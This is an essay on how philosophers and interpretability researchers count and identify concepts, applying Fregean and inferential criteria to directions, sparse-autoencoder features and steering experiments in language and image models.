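In a standard philosophical example, every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. The two concepts still seem to differ, since one is about pumping blood and the other about filtering it, but an extensional count merges them because they apply to the same things. It also merges all concepts that apply to nothing, such as UNICORN and PERPETUAL MOTION MACHINE. Counting possible things as well as actual ones separates the heart and kidney concepts, because a creature with a heart and no kidneys could exist. It doesn't separate the concept of a straight-sided figure with three angles from that of a straight-sided figure with three sides. These are the same figures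 in every possible case, yet a pupil could think about the angles without thinking about the sides.

### What a thinker could learn

Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Like "Orwell is Blair", "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was once informative, but "Hesperus is Hesperus" never was. According to Peacocke's test, which is based on this contrast and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concepts C and D are distinct if and only if there are two complete thoughts that differ at most in that one has C where the other has D, and only one of the two is potentially informative.

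The test correctly separates HEART from KIDNEY, and it helps explain behaviour. For example, someone who wants to see Phosphorus but doesn't know that it is Hesperus will set an alarm for dawn even if Venus is shining outside the window.

Jerry Fodor objected to the theory behind the test, according to which the two concepts differ because they are different senses. People can think of the number two as the only even prime or as Tim's favourite number without realising that these are the same number. In this theory, senses exist outside the mind, as numbers do, so Fodor asked why people couldn't also think of one sense in two ways without realising it. If they could, an identity statement might be informative even though it involved only one sense, and the theory would need something else to explain why.

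People may also treat two descriptions differently even when they are obviously equivalent. Margolis and Laurence cite a study in which American doctors considered an operation. Some read that 66 per cent of patients died within five years, and others that 34 per cent were alive after five years. Those who read the survival rate were far more likely to recommend the operation. This suggests looking directly at how a representation affects the rest of a person's thinking.

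### What a thinker infers

Peacocke distinguishes concepts by their possession conditions, which state what a thinker must do to have them. Roughly, to have the concept AND, a thinker must find it compelling to infer a conjunction from two thoughts, and to infer each thought from the conjunction, without further argument. Anyone who reasons this way has AND, whatever else they believe.

Ned Block gave an example of why such roles matter. He might believe "I am in danger of being run over" or "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". The two beliefs are true in the same circumstances. But if he thinks he is Napoleon, only the belief about "I" will make him jump out of the way.

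DOG has no short list of inferences like the one for AND. If every inference counts toward the concept's identity, then every change of belief changes the concept. Khalidi describes experiments in which Frank Keil and colleagues told children a story about a raccoon. In the story, someone shaved off some of its fur, dyed the rest black with a white stripe, and put a sac of something smelly inside it. Most younger children said the animal was now a skunk, and most older children said it was still a raccoon. If the two groups have different concepts because they draw different inferences, then they weren't disagreeing about raccoons, and a child who gives the other answer when she is older has exchanged one concept for another rather than changed her mind about raccoons.

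One reply is that only some inferences matter, but its defenders must then say which. Khalidi prefers to tell concepts apart partly by their causal history. If the children's concepts at both ages trace back to raccoons in the right way, the concept can stay the same while the theory around it changes. Many psychologists resist this because behaviour depends on a person's present state, and two people in the same state could have different histories. Khalidi answers that biology and geology also classify some things by their origins.

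### What carries it

Margolis and Laurence give an example in which even the inferences are the same. At a party, Bob hears about a famous writer on politics called Noam Chomsky. Later he hears about a famous writer on linguistics called Noam Chomsky and assumes he is someone else. Bob soon forgets the details and remembers only that each is a famous writer. His two concepts apply to the same man and now support the same inferences, yet he can still think that the first Chomsky is not the second.

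We have to look at the vehicles to count two concepts here. Margolis and Laurence use "mental orthography" for the formal properties by which a mind recognises its own symbols when they recur. Bob has two symbols, as if he spelled the name in two ways. Philosophers who speak of mental files say that he has two files on one man, which remain separate even when their contents match. Fodor also treated concepts as symbols. He held that DOG is an atom, meaning that it has no other concepts as parts and that its content depends on a causal connection to dogs rather than on inferences about them. On this account, a child can revise everything she believes about dogs and keep the concept.

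Representations are hard to compare across minds. Frege argued that people can't share mental representations, because each person has their own. Margolis and Laurence reply that two minds could contain instances of the same type of symbol, just as two people can utter the same sentence while each makes their own sounds. This shows that sharing is possible, but we would still need to know which instances belong to the same type. We can use visible shapes to group printed words, but nobody has found an equivalent for brains. Peacocke thinks that one concept may have different representations in different people. Conversely, Georges Rey says that a single mental image of Paris could be used in thoughts about Paris and in thoughts about France. If they are right, counting representations can lead us to count one concept as two, or two as one.

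### Two directions in one network

A hypothetical example shows how the four counts apply to a network. Suppose researchers run 10,000 passages through a language model and examine two directions, A and B, in the same layer. A direction "fires" on a passage when the activation's score along it is above a cut-off. A fires on 100 passages, and B fires on 98 of these and 2 others. All 102 passages are about dogs, but the two where only A fires describe feral dogs, and the two where only B fires are about dog licences. Steering along A makes the model write about packs and hunting, while steering along B makes it write about owners, leads and vets.

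Directions A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.3. To compute this, one scales both directions to length 1, multiplies their matching numbers and adds the products. The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with 4,000 axes typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so A and B probably have something in common. But a step of length 1 along B moves the activation only 0.3 along A.

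Two very different directions can still fire on nearly the same passages. Suppose a network has only two activation values, direction A is (1, 0), and direction B is (0.3, 0.95). If passages about dogs have activations near (5, 5), they score about 5 on A and about 6.25 on B. If all other passages have activations near (0, 0), they score about 0 on both. A cut-off of 3 on either direction then separates the dog passages from the rest.

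| Criterion | How many concepts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same extension, strictly | Two | Four passages activate only one direction |
| Same extension, if an overlap of 0.95 is enough | One | The overlap is 98/102, or about 0.96 |
| Cognitive significance | Not settled | No measurement shows whether equating A with B could be informative to the model |
| Inferential role | Two, if the different effects reflect different inferences | Steering along A and B leads to different text |
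| Vehicle | Two | The directions are about 73 degrees apart |

The single verdict that A and B are one concept depends on how much mismatch is allowed. Suppose a direction C fires on 98 of B's passages and on 2 that neither A nor B fires on, and the 2 of B's passages it misses are ones that A and B share. B and C then share 98 of 102 passages, or about 0.96, just as A and B do. But A and C share only 96 of 104, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but A is not the same as C. Identity is transitive, so high overlap can be evidence that two representations are the same concept, but it can't be what makes them the same.

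Whether A and B count as the same concept also depends on the passages used to compare them. The feral dogs and the licences suggest that A might respond to dogs as animals and B to dogs as pets. The researchers could check this by collecting 1,000 new passages about feral dogs. If A fired on nearly all of them and B on hardly any, the overlap of 0.96 would reflect a sample in which most dogs were pets, much as the overlap between animals with hearts and animals with kidneys reflects which animals happen to exist.

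Peacocke's test is hard to apply because it compares complete thoughts, and a direction is only a possible part of a thought. The researchers would need something like the thought that A-things are B-things, and a sign that the model treats it as new information. Steering gives only indirect evidence about roles, because it measures the text the model writes and not its inferences. The effects could also differ because one push was stronger, so the researchers should compare several strengths. A theorist who thinks that only a core of inferences matters to a concept's identity, such as the inference from being a dog to being an animal, might still count the two directions as one concept if both support that core.

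Which count is useful depends on the purpose. A and B are almost interchangeable for finding passages about dogs, but not for predicting what will happen if someone deletes B from the model. A claim that a model contains some number of concepts therefore needs a counting rule. Separately, the number of features varies with the sparse autoencoder that researchers use.

Counting concepts by their vehicles mostly stops working when the representations are in two different networks. The axes of the two activation spaces have no set correspondence, and the spaces may not even have the same number of axes, so researchers must choose a way to map one space onto the other before they can compute a cosine similarity. Comparing the representations' extensions is still easy. The mapping problem also arises when comparing two brains, and it affects any claim that people and machines share concepts, a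 possibility that the philosopher Patrick Butlin has examined.

### Whose concept a label names

Alice sees Bob arguing with Cathy about a parking space and tells a friend, "Bob believed that Cathy stole his parking spot." Margolis and Laurence point out that this is a good report even if Bob doesn't know Cathy's name and never thought of her as Cathy. Alice chose the name because she and her friend know who Cathy is. Similarly, researchers who label a unit "airplane" choose the word themselves, and it may identify what the unit responds to without matching how the network represents it.

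Räz (2023) makes this case about image classifiers in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. One of his examples is network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They started with images in which every pixel had labels, such as its colour and the object it belonged to. For each unit, they set an activation cut-off that the unit exceeded in only half a per cent of the images, and marked the regions where it did. They then divided the overlap between the marked and labelled regions by the total area the regions covered, the same calculation that gave 98/102 above. In a network trained to recognise scenes, including airfields and hangars, they found units that matched "airplane", although airplanes were not one of the classes it had to predict.

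Räz accepts that such results are evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, such as the one between airplanes and hangars, but doubts that they show which concepts the network has. The method can only assign labels from its list, and the best label on the list may still be wrong. Räz compares this with Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best available explanation may only be the best of a poor set. People who inspect the regions themselves aren't limited to the list, but a region that shows an airplane also shows other things, and the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty about translating an unknown language, where pointing at a thing doesn't settle which aspect of it a word means.

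Another method, testing with concept activation vectors, lets users define a concept with their own examples and counterexamples. A user could include shiny tubes that aren't airplanes and see whether the network separates them from airplanes. Räz thinks this helps, and recommends combining methods and using synthetic images. But any finite set of examples gives only part of a concept's extension, and as with hearts and kidneys, even the full extension doesn't determine the concept's meaning.

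A network may also draw the boundaries of its concepts differently from people. Languages divide up colours differently too, mainly in how many colour concepts they have. Räz discusses work by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who explain the boundaries between colour words as efficient compromises between accuracy and simplicity. If networks make similar compromises, what a unit represents will depend partly on which other concepts the network had to fit in. Räz presents this as an analogy, and researchers dispute whether the theory behind it describes how networks learn.

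### How researchers score automatic descriptions

A language model has too many units for people to describe by hand, so researchers often have another model write the descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work, including the study Keller and Eisenmann discuss, in which Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe units in GPT-2.

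Bills and colleagues scored each description by giving it to a second model, the simulator, along with new text. The simulator predicted how active the neuron would be at each token, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. GPT-4 described about 1,000 neurons well, or roughly one in 300, where "well" means a score of 0.8 or higher. According to Feldhus and Kopf, even a high score is hard to interpret because the simulator is itself an opaque model and may succeed through its own ability to find patterns.

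Besides simulation, they distinguish four families of scores. Input-based scores compare a feature's activity on text that fits the description with its activity on other text. Output-based scores test whether changing the feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the description. Others measure similarity of meaning or rely on human judgement.

Whether a score is input-based or output-based matters for directions A and B. Suppose an automatic pipeline describes both as "dogs". The description fits 102 passages, and each direction fires on 100 of them and on nothing else. An input-based score that only counts hits and misses will be identical for A and B, and high enough that nobody would have reason to look further. Only an output-based score could reveal that steering along A leads to packs and steering along B leads to vets. Feldhus and Kopf report a growing demand for causal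 tests of this kind. They also note that descriptions tend to be too general, change with the prompt and the model that writes them, and can't go beyond what is in the text the researchers used.

### Proxies for concepts

One response is to say that a network has something that plays the concept's role for certain purposes, rather than the concept named in the label. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) calls this a functional concept proxy and defines it relative to a set of tasks. An item in a network is a functional concept proxy if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in the set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside it. A concept, in this account, is a fairly stable, revisable mental representation that explains how its owner succeeds at things such as classifying and inferring.

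Boge doesn't think anyone has shown that present networks have full concepts. A student who has barely heard of epigenetics can later connect it to prions, diabetes and antibiotics, and each connection enriches the concept. Boge argues that a network trained to minimise one fixed measure of error is unlikely to acquire representations that can grow like this. He expects the missing connections to show up as mistakes when the task changes slightly. He offers this only as a reason for caution.

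Defining proxies relative to tasks suits the two directions well. Both could be proxies for DOG when the task is to find passages about dogs, while only B is a proxy for PET DOG when the task is to continue a story. But the definition is also broad. Boge says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for PERSON, and that deep networks are special because they develop proxies nobody built in. He also allows researchers to attribute a proxy based on performance, without finding the item that plays the role. Used this way, "proxy" comes close to being another name for the capacity. Researchers can still test whether it fails outside the set of tasks and whether the network developed it in training.

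Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Networks can similarly succeed by relying on accidental patterns in their data. Boge is worried about the opposite case, an "Actually Smart Hans", where a network succeeds because it has found a property that really predicts the answer but for which people have no concept. His examples include AlphaFold2, which in a 2020 competition predicted about two thirds of the test proteins' structures to within experimental accuracy. If it did so using proxies for unfamiliar properties, no existing label would fit those properties.

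### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, and predict that even the concepts they seem to share will differ when we look closely. Freiesleben (2023) concludes that networks may learn non-human concepts, though he finds that the evidence is against networks storing them in individual units.

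The strength of the claim that machines have different concepts from ours depends on when we count two concepts as different. If a difference over one item is enough, hardly any two people share a concept either. The interesting version of the claim is that the differences matter for explaining what machines do.

Hewitt and colleagues give two examples from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised a pattern for which people had no concept. That is possible, but AlphaGo also searched through future positions, and the search could have produced a surprising move without any single new concept. Chess provides better evidence. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles.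 Since these concepts could be extracted and taught, they are more than labels for winning games. The teaching also shows that people could acquire concepts they had lacked.

Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for concepts like these, because ordinary words encourage researchers to see what they hoped to find. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment*ₘ*, with an *m* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

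Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a longer description in plain English, but say that the description could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house each time and couldn't easily form "houseboat". So their argument is mainly that our vocabulary is inconvenient for talking about machines, not that machines have concepts English cannot express.

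They also tried the idea out on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word *w* to the vocabulary and trained only its vector, *E*ᵥᵥ, leaving all the other weights alone. Each training example had a prompt *x* containing the word, a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, and training looked for the vector that minimises the average of

*L*(*x*, *y*₊, *y*₋),

a loss that is low when the model favours the preferred response. The model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the word.

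To capture Gemma's own notion of a good response, the researchers had it write several responses to each instruction and score them. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they later used the new word to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good ones, the average was 3.2, although the training had never included "not". The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most things a 4, but it shows that the new word can combine with ordinary English. It doesn't show that Gemma had a single concept of a good response beforehand, because training would fit the word to whatever distinguished the two sets of responses.

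The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment in which Hewitt and his collaborators trained a new word on very terse, one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They took this for a failure until they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", and got little more than a few ingredients and the word "Repeat". Explicitly asking for a single sentence didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also had some of the same effect on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

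In the follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models open-ended questions about their new words and had Gemini summarise the answers. The description of a word trained on incorrect answers did mention incorrect answers, but not every question produced something useful. According to the blog post, nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe such words. Researchers can test a description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and comparing the responses. By that test, "lack" matched the new word better than "single-sentence", the label an English speaker would have chosen.

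## Whether one internal structure stands behind many appearances of a thing

A tourist may know the Golden Gate Bridge by name, from photographs, and as "the orange bridge in San Francisco". If she reads that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed, she will expect the orange bridge in the photographs to be closed too. Under one proposed criterion, a system has a concept of a thing only if a single internal structure explains how it deals with that thing across wordings, languages and images.

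A set of separate mechanisms might give all the same answers as a single structure. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans described evidence other than the answers that could tell the two apart.

### Evans's hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Those containing *a* are about John and those containing *b* are about Harry. F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so *a*F means that John is bald.

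Suppose Ann and Bea both understand the same hundred two-word sentences, which are built from twenty words. Ann has a separate disposition for each sentence. Bea has a state for each word and works out what a sentence means from its two words. They will give the same answers about what the sentences mean, but other evidence can tell them apart.

| What happens | Ann (a disposition per sentence) | Bea (a state per word) |
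|---|---|---|
| She learns the language | She must learn each sentence separately | She can understand a new sentence if she has met both its words elsewhere |
| She suffers damage | She can lose *a*F and keep *a*G | If she loses her state for *a*, she loses all ten sentences about John |
| *a* becomes a name for Jack | She must change ten dispositions | She must change one state |

The ten sentences *a*F, *b*G, *c*H and so on up to *j*O contain every word in the language. If Bea can tell which part of each meaning comes from the name, these ten are enough for her to understand the other ninety, whereas Ann would understand only the ten.

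Damage can be even more revealing. Suppose a speaker loses exactly the ten sentences that contain *a*. Of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, only 20 consist of all the sentences that share a word. If the speaker were like Ann and lost ten sentences at random, the probability of such a pattern would be about one in 870 billion. But damage may not be random. Ann's dispositions for similar sentences might lie close together in her brain, so that a single injury destroyed them all, and an investigator would have to rule this out.

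Bea needn't be able to say what any word contributes. Wright (1986) reads Evans as describing dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, rather than things that speakers believe. This makes the idea easier to apply to machines, since people can investigate how a machine's capacity is organised without first agreeing on whether it has beliefs. Researchers can also train a network further or damage it in a chosen place, restore the original and try again.

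### Davies's causal common factor

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a set of conditions for neural networks in 1990. He wanted to define tacit knowledge of a rule, which requires less than having the rule written down inside the system but more than behaving as though the system followed it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) illustrates his conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

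Davies's main condition is causal systematicity. Many inputs to the toy network, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", can be completed using the same fact. The network is causally systematic if one mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", produces "Paris" for all these inputs, and another produces "Berlin" for all the inputs about the Brandenburg Gate. Changing a common factor would change every answer that depends on it, whereas changing one entry in a memorised list, like the one in Block's machine, would change only one answer.

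Davies also required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with similar meanings share some physical property that engages the common factor. He called the second requirement syntactic structure, and argued that networks with distributed representations fail it. Such a network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two phrases share no exact pattern for "coffee", nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will process both.

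Budding replies that an exact match is unnecessary. A language model represents words with similar meanings by vectors that lie close together, and she argues that this is enough to send similar inputs through similar processing. A repeated word satisfies even Davies's strict version at the input, because the first vector the model assigns to the token "coffee" is the same in both phrases, apart from any information about its position. Inputs with no important word in common, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark on the Champ de Mars", are harder because the model can only connect them in later layers. Close vectors also don't guarantee common processing. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar vectors, but the toy network must still treat them differently. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that the processing pathways are identical, and relies on indirect evidence from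 experiments that edit facts.

Meng and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer correctly completed a sentence about, for example, the Space Needle. Then they restored the activations a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The multi-layer perceptrons in the middle layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules work like a memory, in which a representation of the Space Needle retrieves facts about it. To test this, they changed the weights of one such module so that the representation of the Eiffel Tower would retrieve a new location.

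Researchers used a single sentence to change a location stored in the model, then measured how often the new location also appeared in answers to paraphrases (generalisation) and how often unrelated answers stayed the same (specificity). Both were high but not perfect. Some edits also changed answers to questions that were not paraphrases. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model stated that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, we would not expect editing one to change its other answers.

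This is good evidence for a common factor behind one fact, but a concept requires more. In Evans's terms, the experiment is like finding one state behind several ways of saying *a*F. Bea's state for *a* is also involved in *a*G, *a*H and every other sentence about John. Likewise, a concept of the Eiffel Tower should be involved in answers about its location, height and builder. Editing the tower's location can't show this, because a successful edit doesn't change the other answers. Editing the representation used to retrieve all the facts about the tower would be a closer test.

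The location of the common factor is also uncertain. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places the restoration method had picked out. Budding suggests that a common factor might span several layers, or that networks might store the same information more than once. She describes the evidence as preliminary.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

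Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections. They argue that language models have a basic form of it, which they call conceptual understanding. In their view, a model has this when it connects different appearances of a thing through one internal feature.

They also explain why training to predict the next token should produce such features. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways and languages. Whichever description a text uses, the same facts about the bridge help to predict what comes next. A model that represents all the descriptions in one way can apply what it learns from one to the others. But Beckmann and Queloz say that a model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions. Similarly, a model will learn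 to represent different descriptions in one way only if that improves its predictions, so their argument gives a reason to expect shared features but doesn't guarantee any particular one.

Their main example is from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The team found a feature that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge and tested it in three ways.

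The first test of the Golden Gate Bridge feature was for sensitivity, meaning whether the feature is active when the bridge comes up. It was active for the bridge's name and for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and for images of the bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would pass this test too, so the second test was for specificity, meaning whether only the Golden Gate Bridge makes the feature highly active. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly, but its strongest activations occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

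The third test was steering. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature, holding it at a fixed value whatever the input. They set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence with no physical form. With the feature clamped, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its towers. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to a steered version, called Golden Gate Claude.

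Beckmann and Queloz use the steering result to argue that the bridge feature causally influences what the model writes, although such extreme steering is weak evidence about how much the feature normally contributes. They are answering a sceptic who argues that a correlation with the bridge doesn't make the feature a representation of it, because any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with what the text is about.

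The sensitivity results matter more than the steering results for deciding whether one structure handles the bridge in all its forms. But a single direction can respond to two things that the model represents separately. Suppose that, in a network with two activation values, text about the bridge gives (5, 0), pictures of it give (0, 5), and everything else gives (0, 0). The direction (0.7, 0.7) scores 3.5 on both text and pictures, even though text affects only the first value and pictures only the second. A researcher who looked only at the scores would report a single feature for both.

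This explanation is unlikely for images in Templeton and colleagues' experiment, because they trained the dictionary on text alone. In the toy network, a dictionary trained only on text would have found the direction (1, 0), on which the pictures score zero. Pictures did activate the feature in Claude, so the model's own activations for pictures and text about the bridge must have something in common. This reasoning doesn't apply to different languages, because the training text included them.

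A direct version of Evans's damage test would be to remove the feature and see which abilities the model loses. If one structure supports everything the model does with the bridge, the model's answers should get worse for all four kinds of input: the English name, the Chinese name, the descriptions and the photographs. If only some got worse, the others would have to depend on something else.

Templeton and colleagues found millions of other features in the same model, some of them quite abstract. One, which they labelled "transit infrastructure", responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes that Tarng and colleagues reported in 2025. It responded to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. The code and the colon look nothing alike, so a detector for a particular shape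 or string of characters can't explain these responses.

### The same concept in different languages

Translation is a useful test because words for the same thing in different languages often have no tokens in common. In *Traces of Meaning and Binding in LLMs*, Bau (2026) asks whether a language model has concepts or only patterns of words, and describes a progression inside models from tokens to representations that don't depend on a particular language. Two earlier studies tested for such representations by changing a model's activations.

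In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas and colleagues asked models to translate single words. They copied activations from one translation prompt into another that used a different word and different languages. This let them change either the thing the model named or the language of its answer without changing the other. For example, a model that was about to write the Chinese word for "owl" might write the Chinese word for "lemon" instead. The model must therefore represent the thing and the output language separately enough for researchers to change one at a time.

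This doesn't yet show that different languages lead to the same representation of lemons. Dumas and colleagues tested that by averaging the activations for the same concept across several languages and inserting the average. Suppose the activation for "lemon" in language *L* is

*h*ₗ = *c* + *n*ₗ,

where *c* is a part common to all the languages and *n*ₗ is a part specific to one. Averaging leaves *c* unchanged, while the specific parts tend to cancel. If there were no common part, the average would be a blend of unrelated activations, and should make a poor substitute for any of them. The average in fact improved the models' translations. This result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder.

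Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features were specific to each language. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. The paper also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. This suggests that larger models share more between languages, although a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

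These experiments fit Davies's idea of a common factor well, since one change has the corresponding effect in every language. But they used simple words with close translations, so they provide less evidence about concepts that languages divide up differently, or about things that appear in only one language in the training data.

### When the dictionary is at fault

In both studies, the Anthropic researchers used learned dictionaries to find their features. One entry for a thing in such a dictionary doesn't imply that the model has one structure for it, and several entries don't imply several structures. Studies of sparse autoencoders have found both problems.

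Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same text, varying only the random numbers that training started from. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features had only 30 per cent of them in common. Since the language model was the same each time, the differences must come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are one useful way to break down a model's activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

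The size of the dictionary also affects whether its entries can match concepts one to one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers a model layer that represents *n* concepts and a dictionary with *m* entries. If *m* is smaller than *n*, some concepts must be missing or share an entry, and if *m* is larger, some entries must be unused or duplicate others. Nobody knows *n*, and it may have no single right value, for the same reasons that concepts are hard to count.

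Leask and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of dictionary size with two experiments. In the first, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others could only replace entries it already had. In the second, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary to see whether those directions had parts. An entry for Einstein was roughly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A large dictionary can thus have a separate entry for something a smaller one describes with several general entries. Neither dictionary shows whether the model has a structure for Einstein or combines the parts each time.

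In another 2025 study, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights that had not been trained on text. An automatic scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those of trained models. A random network's activations still carry some information about its input tokens, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active whenever a certain word occurs. A coherent set of examples for a feature is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a concept. A feature that responds to the same thing in different languages, or in both text and images, is more persuasive evidence, because nothing in a random network would make its representations of a photograph of a bridge and the bridge's Chinese name similar.

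Zhang and Wang's own study covered more than 600 sparse autoencoders and over 28,000 features. They suspected that earlier evaluations had given too much weight to features that hardly matter. They therefore measured each feature's dominance, the average share of the total activation that it contributes. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i* on input *x*, its share is

|*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ(*x*)|.

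One study tested whether features have a single meaning by scoring automatic descriptions of them, as Bills and colleagues had done. In this version, a second model used the description to rank three passages by how active the feature was on each. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, but the opposite would be better, since a mistake about a dominant feature distorts more of an explanation. The most dominant features also had more near-duplicates, about 1.64 times as many as the average active feature in a typical dictionary.

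In Pythia-160M, a small model, a feature dictionary appears to have divided one direction between two entries according to context, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. One feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together, so their activity alone would suggest that they represent different things. However, the directions they add to the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and when Zhang and Wang inserted each direction where neither feature was naturally active, the effects on the model's output were almost the same. A researcher who tested only the first feature would find it inactive on possessives, and might wrongly conclude that the model treats the two cases separately.

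Sparse autoencoders can also hide the relation between a general concept and a specific one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder on three models' representations of images. When a feature for tennis rackets is active, a feature for tennis should be active too, but often it isn't, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. The training penalty encourages this, since it is lower when a tennis racket activates one feature instead of two. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger.

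Most of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues recovered had only two levels. They attribute this mainly to how people train sparse autoencoders, because the pattern was similar for all three image models. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the image models could share a weakness.

One example does seem to reflect the model. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, had a general feature that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These look quite different, but captions use the word "pool" for all of them. So a single structure may group things that share a word rather than the many appearances of one thing. To support the claim that a model has the concept of a swimming pool, researchers would have to check that the structure leaves out billiards tables.

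### Patchworks in the network itself

Faults in a dictionary don't show whether a network is fragmented or unified. Freiesleben examines evidence about the networks' own units, mostly in older image classifiers. He proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

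Individual units meet these conditions poorly. In the study that introduced network dissection, even the best example units overlapped by at most 30 per cent with the image regions that people had labelled, and the study counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 4 per cent. In ResNet, one of the networks it examined, up to 37 units counted as detectors for airplanes. When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, although it fell by 50 per cent in one case. Freiesleben expects that ResNet would still recognise most airplanes if all 37 units were removed. That estimate is uncertain, because when several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even if removing all of them would have a large one.

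The networks could still have a single structure for airplanes that is spread across many units, just as Bea's state for *a* could involve many neurons. Freiesleben himself accepts that networks learn general features, partly because people can reuse much of a trained network for a new task with little extra training.

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that networks often handle a subject through disconnected components that each work only locally. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis and gives two reasons for it. The first is that a network can fit the same data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork first. The second is that once the patchwork predicts well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with something simpler.

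Freeborn's example of successful unification is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. With twelve numbers there are 144 sums. A network can memorise them one by one, as Ann learned her sentences, or it can find a procedure that works for all of them. Researchers can tell which it has done by leaving some sums out of training, because a network that has only memorised the others will fail on these. Some networks memorise for a long time and then suddenly begin to answer the missing sums correctly, which researchers call grokking. Beckmann and Queloz note that when this happens, the networks usually become simpler inside.

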